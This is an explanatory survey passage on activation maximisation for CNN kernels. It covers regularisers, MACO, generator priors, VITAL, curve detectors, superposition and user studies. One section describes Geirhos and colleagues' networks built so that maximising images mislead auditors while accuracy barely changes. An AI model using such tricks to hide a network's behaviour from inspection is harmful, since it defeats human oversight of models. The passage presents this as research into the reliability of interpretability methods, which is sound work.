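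A third picture, in which every row rises evenly through 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, shows the effect of $\beta$:

| Picture | Squared norm | Total variation, $\beta=1$ | Total variation, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth with one edge | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Noisy | 8 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Even ramp | 6.2 | 4 | 1.3 |

With $\beta=1$, a sharp edge and a gradual change of the same height receive the same penalty. With $\beta=2$, a gradual change in three equal steps receives a third of the sharp edge's penalty, so the search favours softer edges. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed pictures from a layer's responses, the pictures had isolated spikes with $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta=2$ removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out. They later used both of their penalties for activation maximisation in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015).

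A penalty can change which picture scores highest. Suppose a kernel responds to the noisy picture with 20 and to the smooth one with 10. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the noisy picture scores $20 - 9.4 = 10.6$ and the smooth one $10 - 2 = 8$, so the noisy picture scores higher. If pruning halves both responses, the scores become $10 - 9.4 = 0.6$ and $5 - 2 = 3$, and the smooth picture scores higher. A viewer would see a fine pattern for the dense kernel and a clean edge for the pruned one, although the pruned kernel still responds twice as strongly to the fine pattern. The same $\lambda$ can therefore affect the two networks differently.

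### Blurring and random movement

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A simple blur along a row adds half of each pixel's value to a quarter of each neighbour's. It turns fine grain such as 0, 1, 0, 1 into an even grey in one step, but only softens an edge such as 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, ¼, ¾, 1. The ascent can sharpen the edge again before the next blur.

In one of their settings, Yosinski and colleagues blur the image every four optimisation steps. According to Olah and colleagues, blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty that grows with frequency, and like total variation it suppresses real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly over pixels of similar value, preserves edges better.

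Transformation robustness takes a different approach. Before each step, the code moves the picture slightly at random, and the search looks for a picture that activates the unit on average over these changes:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over many of them. Olah and colleagues use the following sequence at each step:

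1. Pad the picture by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop off the padding.

Strides and pooling create a grid that stays fixed while the picture moves. A fine pattern that lines up with the grid in one step is out of line in the next, so its gains tend to cancel. A broad shape hardly changes when it moves by a few pixels, so it keeps growing. Unlike a smoothness penalty, this method does not penalise sharp edges. But a kernel tuned to one exact angle or size also loses some response, and its picture may make it look less selective than it is.

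These methods are still in common use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation still gives artefacts like those in adversarial examples, and deals with them by rotating, scaling and cropping. *Hypersolid* (2026) combines total variation, shifts of up to 32 pixels and a slight blur every 50 steps to reconstruct pictures from a network's responses. However, Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that for recent architectures no number of them gives a readable picture.

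### Searching in Fourier space

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that change at every pixel. It gives each wave a complex number, whose magnitude is the wave's strength and whose phase sets where its crests fall. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues therefore adjust these numbers, $z$, instead of the pixels, and obtain the picture as

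$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and $w$ multiplies each wave by a fixed weight that is larger for broad waves. A step in $z$ then changes broad shapes more than fine detail. If the weight is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly under plain gradient ascent. This is because the weight acts once on the gradient and once more on the way back to the picture. The gap is smaller with Adam, the optimiser that Olah and colleagues used, which evens out step sizes.

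Regularisation can also affect colour. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph usually rise and fall together, so a change in overall brightness is more common than a change in one colour alone. One method measures these correlations in the training photographs and optimises three uncorrelated variables, which a fixed matrix converts to red, green and blue. The colours in the resulting images therefore depend partly on the training set's overall colour statistics, even for a kernel whose response does not depend on colour.

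This change of variables, called preconditioning, leaves every image available and every optimum still an optimum. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently pushes towards them. But when there are many local optima, the search may end in a different one, as Zhu and Cangelosi also suggest. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether their method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser, though they found that it seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all the other regularisers turned off.

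Researchers often also add penalties. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) searches in Fourier space with two penalties, an L2 penalty on the waves and a second, to promote dark backgrounds, on the absolute pixel values. As with blanked pixels, a viewer who didn't know about the second penalty could easily mistake the darkness for something the unit detects.

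### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

The Fourier method still lets the search make the fine waves as strong as it likes. Fel and colleagues averaged the wave strengths of pictures that it produced for a vision transformer, and found far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs have. They saw no such excess in LeNet or VGG. Their own method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

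$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big]$$

MACO changes only the phases of the waves that make up an image and keeps their strengths fixed. Changing a phase slides a wave sideways, and an edge forms where the crests of many waves line up. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO needs no regularisation weight $\lambda$, and its only transformations are random crops, which cover about a quarter of the picture on average, and added noise.

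The regularisers also lowered the response in tests on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. The full method reached an average class score of 5.12. Without the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant regions, the score rose to 11.7, but the pictures' distance from photographs of their class also rose, from 572 to 707 on the measure that Fel and colleagues used. They conclude that plausible pictures don't necessarily maximise the score. The blurring and rotation that Linse and colleagues applied with ResNet-18 also lowered the response.

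MACO gives every picture the same amount of each frequency, before any final adjustment for display. The overall amount of fine detail is therefore fixed in advance and is not evidence of what the kernel responds to. If pruning shifted a kernel's strongest response to coarser patterns, its MACO picture would still have as much fine detail as the unpruned kernel's, although the detail might be arranged differently. Another method would probably be better for testing whether pruning removes sensitivity to fine texture.

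### Image generators as priors

A prior is an assumption about which pictures are likely in the first place. The methods above use simple priors that researchers wrote down by hand, apart from a few averages over photographs. A learned prior comes from a network trained on many photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, use an image generator $G$ that turns a code, a list of numbers $y$, into a realistic picture. The search adjusts only the code:

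$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big(a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big)$$

Gradients pass back from the unit to the picture and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The result looks far more like a photograph because the search can reach only pictures that the generator can make. Nguyen and colleagues improved the pictures further by limiting each number in the code to the range that real photographs produce.

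When a generator network produces the image, it is hard to know whether a realistic bird reflects the unit or the generator. One test used three classifiers, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. This is good evidence that the units determine much of what the pictures show, at least for class outputs.

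The generator learned to reconstruct photographs from the responses of CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, and its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. The greater depth of these networks may also have hindered the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues say that finding a prior that works equally well across architectures, and so allows networks to be compared, is an open problem. A pruned network can keep its architecture, but it is unclear whether that is enough to make its pictures comparable with those of the unpruned network. Pictures also looked worse for networks trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet, so a difference in quality between two networks may reflect how well each is trained.

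*Deep Image Prior* (2017) regularises images without training photographs by using an untrained generator whose structure alone favours natural-looking pictures. It reconstructed pictures from AlexNet's responses much more clearly than total variation did, especially for deep layers.

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, nudge each step towards a higher response. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a picture under the diffusion model, their method aims to draw pictures with probability proportional to

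$$p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the nudge. It therefore produces a range of typical pictures instead of one extreme. They compared it with MACO on 100 features of a vision model called DINOv3, where a feature is a learned combination of units. They adjusted the methods to reach similar responses, so the gain in realism did not come from a much weaker response. An automatic image-quality score averaged 0.58 for their pictures and 0.42 for MACO's.

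Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train an image generator whose codes are organised by the responses of the chosen units. They then change the code directly instead of searching for each picture.

Generators can also add their own artefacts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* searches the code space of an image decoder, where most codes fall between −3 and 3. The decoder had little training outside that range and produces oversaturated, overexposed pictures unless further penalties keep the codes within the range.

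### Matching real activations: VITAL

Regularisation can also use the activations that photographs produce inside the network. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with a set of reference photographs, which are random examples of the class or, for a kernel, the patches of training photographs with the highest average activation. It then adjusts the picture until the channels in several layers have the same distribution of values as for the reference photographs.

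The comparison sorts each channel's values in the new picture and in a reference, then matches them by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 0, 9, 2 for the new picture and 1, 0, 6, 2 for the reference. The largest value in the new picture, 9, gets the largest reference value, 6, as its target. The full list of targets is 2, 0, 6, 1, and the mean squared difference is $(9+0+9+1)/4 = 4.75$. Gradient steps on the picture reduce this difference. Because values are matched by rank, not position, the new picture doesn't have to copy the layout of any photograph. The method discourages repeating one motif everywhere, since that produces too many high values in some channels.

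For a kernel inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to that kernel. Without these weights, the image for a kernel that detects beaks might include grass, because grass often appears behind birds. They still add total variation and L2 penalties to remove small artefacts.

In the VITAL paper's tests on ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, against 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text, named the class correctly for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's. MACO's results are surprisingly low, given that Fel and colleagues had found that six other classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of their MACO pictures for ResNet50V2. The two groups used different networks and picture sizes, so MACO's performance probably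 depends a lot on the setup.

VITAL shows what the network responds to in photographs that already activate the kernel strongly, instead of directly maximising the kernel's response. Görgün and colleagues suggest using it to study how pruning affects a network. If researchers choose separate reference photographs for the dense and pruned networks, some of the difference between the resulting images may come from the photographs rather than from pruning.

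### Several pictures for one unit

A search that rewards differences between several pictures of one unit needs a way to measure them. Olah and colleagues use a diversity term based on the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions. For channels $A_i$ and $A_j$, its entry is

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{\text{positions}} A_i\,A_j$$

Writing $G_a$ for the Gram matrix of picture $a$, treated as a list of numbers, the diversity term is

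$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a} \frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}$$

Each fraction is 1 when two pictures activate the same combination of channels in the same proportions, and 0 when they activate entirely different channels. The search maximises $C$ together with the unit's response to all the pictures. Because the Gram matrix ignores position, moving the same motif to another corner barely raises $C$, so the pictures have to differ in texture or content.

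For one GoogLeNet unit, this produced several kinds of ball. For another, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to seemingly unrelated things. This matters when comparing networks, because a single search might find a cat on the dense network and a car on the pruned one, even if the unit responds to both in each network.

The diversity term does not distinguish meaningful differences between pictures from other differences. A viewer might want footballs, golf balls and tennis balls in separate pictures, but the term may split them less naturally. It can also favour a picture that differs from the others but activates the unit less.

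### The dispute over what regularisers remove

Those who favour regularisation regard the high-frequency patterns as a flaw in the search. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the structured noise in adversarial examples is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Olah and colleagues call the patterns a kind of cheating, a way to activate units that doesn't occur in real life. On this view, removing the patterns discards no information about how the network handles photographs.

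An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems criticises researchers for tuning these methods until the pictures look intelligible. The published methods support this description. Yosinski and colleagues picked four of 300 random combinations of settings by looking at the pictures they produced. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes successive regularisers as improvements in "intuitive appeal", and reports that networks still process the resulting pictures largely along different paths from those they use for photographs.

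The essay compares this tuning to trying many statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Pictures made this way can suggest what a kernel detects, but they can't confirm that kernels detect intelligible things, because researchers discarded the settings that gave unintelligible pictures. The essay adds that nobody has conclusively shown that natural images lack the high-frequency patterns, and cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019).

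Regularisers do bias the picture, as critics say, and this follows from the formula. Zhou and colleagues point out that subtracting $\lambda R(x)$ is equivalent to assuming that pictures have probabilities proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. Under that assumption, total variation with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$ makes the smooth 4 × 4 picture above about 2.5 million times as probable as the noisy one. This preference for smoothness may be reasonable for photographs, but it doesn't come from the kernel. Some developers of these methods accept the criticism. Fel and colleagues say that an informative picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, and Zhou and colleagues say that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

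It is still an open question whether the bias hides anything the network uses. To show that it doesn't, defenders of regularisation could filter the high frequencies out of photographs the network has never seen, and check that the kernel's responses and the network's accuracy barely change. They would also need to show that different regularisers give pictures with the same content for the same kernel, since a feature that appears under only one regulariser probably comes from that regulariser.

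The critics would have to show that removing fine patterns from photographs changes the kernel's response or the network's labels, and that this effect is not visible in the regularised picture. A strong response to synthetic noise isn't enough, because the noise may never occur in practice. To show that tuning exaggerates intelligibility, they could fix all the settings in advance, apply them to a random sample of kernels, and count how many pictures remain intelligible.

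Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with altered classes comes closest to a direct test, because they knew what each unit should have learned. But they altered the classes by shuffling, swapping colours and blurring, which doesn't cover the disputed case of faint, fine textures. Training a network on some classes that differ only in such a texture would show whether a given regulariser can reveal a preference for it or replaces it with something more familiar.

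## What a maximising image does and does not establish about a kernel

Suppose the maximising image for a kernel shows curved lines, and that none of them come from the regulariser. A researcher who then calls the kernel a curve detector could mean any of four things:

1. This image excites the kernel strongly.
2. The kernel detects curves, which is what a viewer sees in the image.
3. The kernel responds to curves in ordinary photographs, and to little else.
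4. The network uses the kernel to recognise curves when it classifies photographs.

Activation maximisation by itself supports only the claim that the kernel responds strongly to the resulting image. A claim about what the network does requires three further premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

### The premises and their evidence

To judge whether a kernel responds strongly to an optimised image, researchers have to compare the recorded target value with the kernel's responses to photographs. Optimised images usually produce much higher values than photographs do, as Geirhos and colleagues found for ResNet-50, but an image from a search that stopped at a poor local optimum may not.

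To say that the kernel detects curves, a researcher has to assume that the curves cause the response, and not a colour or texture that appears along with them. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, point out that one patch of a picture usually contains several such features. Their method starts from a photograph and looks for a changed picture $\hat x$ that keeps the chosen kernel's channel $A_i$ as it was while silencing the other channels in the layer. Apart from factors for picture size, it minimises

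$$\frac{\|\hat A_i - A_i\|_2}{\|A_i\|_2} + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\|\hat A_j\|_1}{\sum_{j\neq i}\|A_j\|_1} + \beta\,\|\hat x\|_1,$$

where $\hat A$ is a channel's response to the changed picture, and the last term removes anything the response doesn't need. One first-layer kernel was active in regions of several colours, but the changed picture suggested that it responds only to green. The method assumes that every irrelevant feature excites some other kernel in the same layer. It also worked less well in the middle of VGG-16, where the other kernels were harder to silence, probably because their features overlap more. A more direct test is to draw simple shapes and vary one property at a time.

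The next premise is that the kernel responds to much the same features in ordinary photographs as in the maximising image. A kernel could respond most strongly to clean curves but also respond weakly, and far more often, to something else. The few photographs with the highest responses don't rule this out, because they too show only what the kernel responds to most strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore samples photographs at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest response.

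Photographs also have a weakness, because features in them occur together. The units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* often respond at the edges of objects, but they also respond where fine detail meets a smooth area without any object boundary, so they are not boundary detectors. Photographs show which features matter in practice, and drawn shapes can separate the ones that occur together.

Whether the network uses the kernel for curves depends on the later layers, which might give the kernel's channel little weight or use it for something else. The natural test is to remove the kernel, for example by setting its channel to zero, and see whether accuracy falls only on photographs where curves should matter. Neither outcome is quite conclusive, because accuracy may hold up if other kernels detect the same thing, and it may fall because zeroing the channel gives later layers inputs that did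 not occur in training.

### Curve detectors

The best-studied case is a group of ten units in Inception V1, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied them in *Curve Detectors* (2020) because researchers disagree about whether networks represent meaningful features, which are properties of images that people can put into words. The units' maximising images always showed curves, even when the search rewarded differences between the images. This is good evidence against a second feature that activates the units just as strongly, but not against one that activates them less.

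For one of these units, Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He had drawn the same number from each band of response. The labels matched the responses well:

- Strong responses came from curves like the one in the maximising image.
- Weak positive responses came from flawed curves, which were too flat or slightly turned.
- Values near zero before the ReLU came mostly from straight lines and pictures without arcs.
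- The most negative values came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the previous layer's activations by the unit's weights to measure how much each input contributed, and found that the contributions came from the curves. Many of the photographs with the strongest responses showed clocks, which could have led a viewer to conclude that the unit detects clocks.

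Drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. The researchers also drew angles, to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the unit. The unit responded when one arm of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and it responded more strongly as they made the corner rounder. But very small changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations, so the detector is less steady than the maximising image suggests.

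The evidence that the unit responds to little else is weaker. It is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of response by its contribution to the unit's average output, clear and flawed curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy photographs. This is plausible, since many of the remaining photographs contained faint curves, but a secondary function remains possible.

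There is even less evidence about what the network uses the unit for. The unit's average output roughly indicates how much influence it could have, but not what later layers do with it, and the article reports no test of classification with the curve detectors removed. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later worked out the detection algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network in *Curve Circuits* (2021). This greatly strengthens the case that the units detect curves, but it concerns the layers before them, not the later layers that use their output.

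A unit one layer later shows why several kinds of evidence are necessary. In the tests with drawn curves, it seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other orientations. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Networks built to give misleading images

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if somebody can change a unit's maximising image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They did this by adding parts to networks that have almost no effect on a unit's response to photographs but dominate its response when someone optimises an image. This is possible because optimised images differ so much from photographs, both in appearance and in the size of the responses they produce.

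Researchers could give the class units in Inception V1 one another's maximising images, or make a unit's maximising image show the Mona Lisa. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image, with no change in accuracy. A similar manipulation worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples and lowered its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

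In these networks, the maximising image does excite the unit, but it gives no information about how the unit responds to photographs. An auditor therefore can't rely on maximising images when the network comes from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour.

Ordinary training doesn't build networks to mislead anyone. This is a good objection to these experiments, since they show what is possible and not how often it happens. Geirhos and colleagues describe the manipulated networks as a proof of concept, and they went on to test a network that nobody had altered.

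### Does the network process optimised images like photographs?

If the maximising image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. To test this in an unmodified Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues made ten maximising images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. They used class units because we know what each one should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" unit.

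At each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two lists of numbers put the same items in the same order. They did this for photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), for photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and for optimised images against photographs of their class ($s_{\text{opt}}$). The score for a layer is

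$$\frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that an optimised image of a cat is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of, say, an aeroplane is.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the maximising images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

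An ordinary shift in subject matter doesn't explain the low scores of optimised images. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets were still much more alike than optimised images and ImageNet photographs were.

The check compares activations position by position, so a picture that repeats a cat's face in every corner may score badly even if each face activates the right units. A low score in the earliest layers also matters little, because two pictures can show the same object with different edges and colours. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but say that a good picture should match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and the pictures also scored poorly in many of those layers.

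The experiment covered only class units in one network, with one visualisation method, so its meaning for a kernel in the middle of a network is less clear. A picture passes through fewer layers to reach an early kernel, and the curve detectors in the same network respond to photographs much as their pictures suggest. VITAL, which matches activations in several layers to those of photographs, might score better, although it ignores position.

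A picture could also score highly and still mislead the viewer about what the unit detects. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a unit may detect only grass, but a realistic picture of a cow on grass would still pass the check.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a maximising image is guaranteed to be informative. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that maps every picture to a response between 0 and 1. An observer receives the pictures with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values. This is more than a real search provides, because a real search may not find the true extremes. The observer must then predict $f(x)$ for any new picture $x$.

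Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no other way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. The proof uses pairs of units with the same extremes. Take pictures with a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, and two units:

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x).$$

Both units have their lowest response, 0, at a black pixel and their highest, 1, at a white one. At $x=\tfrac12$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Someone who knows only the extremes must predict the same response at $x=\tfrac12$ for both units, so the prediction is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The first unit also gives 0 for every darker grey, and the second gives 1 for every lighter one, but a very slight slope in the flat parts would remove these ties and change almost nothing else. One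 ReLU is enough to build either function, so the result does not depend on strange functions that training would never produce.

Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the observer knows about the unit | Is a good prediction of the response guaranteed? | Can the observer always tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
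| It is made of linear pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No, though the error bound may fall to a quarter of the range | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several pixels | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

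The "no" for linear units depends on how the image is limited. With pixels between −1 and 1, the Sobel kernel's best patch depends only on the signs of its weights. A kernel with $\tfrac43$ in place of each positive weight and $-\tfrac43$ in place of each negative one has the same best patch and the same highest response, 8. But for an edge that covers only the middle row, the Sobel kernel's response is 4 and the other's is about 2.7. If the norm is limited instead, the two kernels have different best patches, and each patch reveals its kernel's weights. This is why the maximising image of a first-layer kernel can be a copy of its weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction reliable for linear units in the same way.

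A kernel could behave differently after pruning even if its maximising image stayed the same. Comparing only the images from before and after pruning would then miss the change.

The theorems show that for almost every unit there is another with the same extremes and a very different response to some picture, but not that training is likely to produce both. The result for trained networks covers any network that minimises its expected error on some distribution of data, and the proof uses a distribution chosen to suit the required function. The result therefore doesn't show that two networks trained on ImageNet could differ so much. The main theorem also concerns the largest error over all possible pictures, including ones that no camera would produce.

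Observers can therefore do well on real units, and in some tests people predict responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction here, but say that an observer has no known way to tell in advance whether a given unit is misleading. They leave open whether ImageNet and ordinary training tend to produce units that are easier to predict.

The point about ordinary training is thus a reasonable answer to the manipulated networks but only a partial answer to the theorems. It does not explain the low similarity scores, which came from an ordinary network. Those scores are hard to extend to hidden kernels, however, so they justify testing each picture against photographs but not discarding all the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods. The theorems also apply to lists of top examples,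 so adding only the few photographs with the highest responses would not avoid the problem. Photographs with mid-range responses supply some of the information that the extremes leave out.

### Units that respond to several things

A maximising image can correctly show one thing a unit detects and still be incomplete, because the unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that networks often contain such units. Photographs may confirm that a polysemantic unit detects what the image shows, even though it also responds to other things.

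A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A layer with $n$ units can have only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. For example, suppose two units represent three features, with wheels giving the activations (1, 0), fur (0, 1) and letters (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to wheels and, somewhat less, to letters. Maximising its activation would probably produce an image of wheels, and neither unit alone represents letters.

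If features are directions, researchers can maximise a direction instead of a unit. With $v_i$ for the weight given to channel $i$, the target becomes

$$a_v(x) = \sum_i v_i\,A_i(x),$$

with each channel reduced to one number as before. In the example, the direction (0.7, 0.7) responds to letters with about 1 and to wheels or fur alone with 0.7. But a picture with both wheels and fur gives 1.4, more than letters do. Superposition works best if such combinations are rare in photographs, and nothing stops gradient ascent from creating them. Changing the target therefore doesn't remove the need to check the picture against photographs.

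### Finding directions to maximise

One way to find a direction is to train a simple linear classifier on a layer's activations, using photographs with and without a chosen concept, such as a horse. *Probing the Probes* tested such directions for 148 concepts in ResNet-50. The classifiers were right 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a second set of classifiers without any examples of the concept. In place of photographs of horses, for instance, they used photographs without horses that the first classifier had wrongly labelled as containing them. The second set of classifiers still recognised the concept 74% of the time.

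The two directions for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The directions for the related but different concepts "sink" and "toilet" scored 0.44. Much of what a "horse" direction detects may therefore be whatever tends to appear with horses. A viewer who knows the label is likely to look for a horse in the picture and overlook the rest.

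Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. They are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations $z$ from a few active features at a time:

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(z)$ is how active the feature is. A penalty during training keeps most of the $f_i$ at or near zero. Researchers can apply activation maximisation to $f_i$ as they would to a unit.

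Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of Inception V1. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the combined feature grew weaker and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the idea that the unit mixes two detectors, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses, just as maximising images depend on the regulariser. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey.

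Features in Inception V1 can also spread across a layer's parallel branches, which have kernels of different sizes. Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch, but training on all the branches of a layer together showed that even the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of their weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers. If this is common, a single kernel's maximising image often shows only part of a feature, and removing that kernel would weaken the feature without eliminating it. Researchers can also try to separate a unit's functions by pruning its inputs.

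Finding a cleaner feature still doesn't show that the network uses it. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested this by changing the weights. The network was a ResNet-18 adapted to ten ImageNet classes, with a sparse autoencoder on its last layer before classification. Activation maximisation on one feature produced round objects with the texture of a golf ball. To suppress a feature, Flovik reduced the final weights $w_{ij}$, which connect activation $j$ to class $i$:

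$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|).$$

The number $c_j$ is the feature's share in activation $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. This is direct evidence that the network uses the feature, but it is an easy case, because a feature so close to the output that is active mainly for one class is very likely to matter for that class. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, suppressing a feature had more effect on other classes.

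A feature for towers was active for photographs of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, probably because the network also recognises churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the network had treated towers as evidence against a chain saw. Neither a maximising image nor the photographs with the highest responses would have revealed these differences.

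## How well people understand kernels from these images

A maximising image is useful only if the person looking at it forms a correct idea of the kernel. Researchers have tested this with a practical definition of "interpretable": people who have seen example images for a unit can predict how it responds to images they haven't seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

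$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

Subtracting the accuracy of people who see no examples matters because the test images often contain clues that can let these people beat random guessing. Without the subtraction, accuracy overstates how much the examples helped.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such experiment on units inside a network, Inception V1. Participants saw nine maximising images for a unit and nine minimising images, optimised to lower its response. Alongside these were two photographs, one that produced a very high response and one that produced a very low response. Participants had to pick the one with the high response, so guessing would be right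 50% of the time.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 ± 4% of the time when shown maximising images (the margins are two standard errors). They were close to chance without any example images, so the maximising images helped. Accuracy rose to 92 ± 2% when the examples were photographs that produced extreme responses, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence when shown photographs.

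In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider: accuracy was 72% with maximising images and 91% with photographs. Many publications present a unit with only one maximising image and no minimising ones. In that format accuracy was 64%, compared with 73% for one photograph. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as examples when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of maximising images think it is a strength that these images aren't tied to natural ones, because this should isolate the feature more precisely. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict how a classifier handles photographs, but it leaves open whether maximising images are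 better for predicting responses to things that the photographs don't contain.

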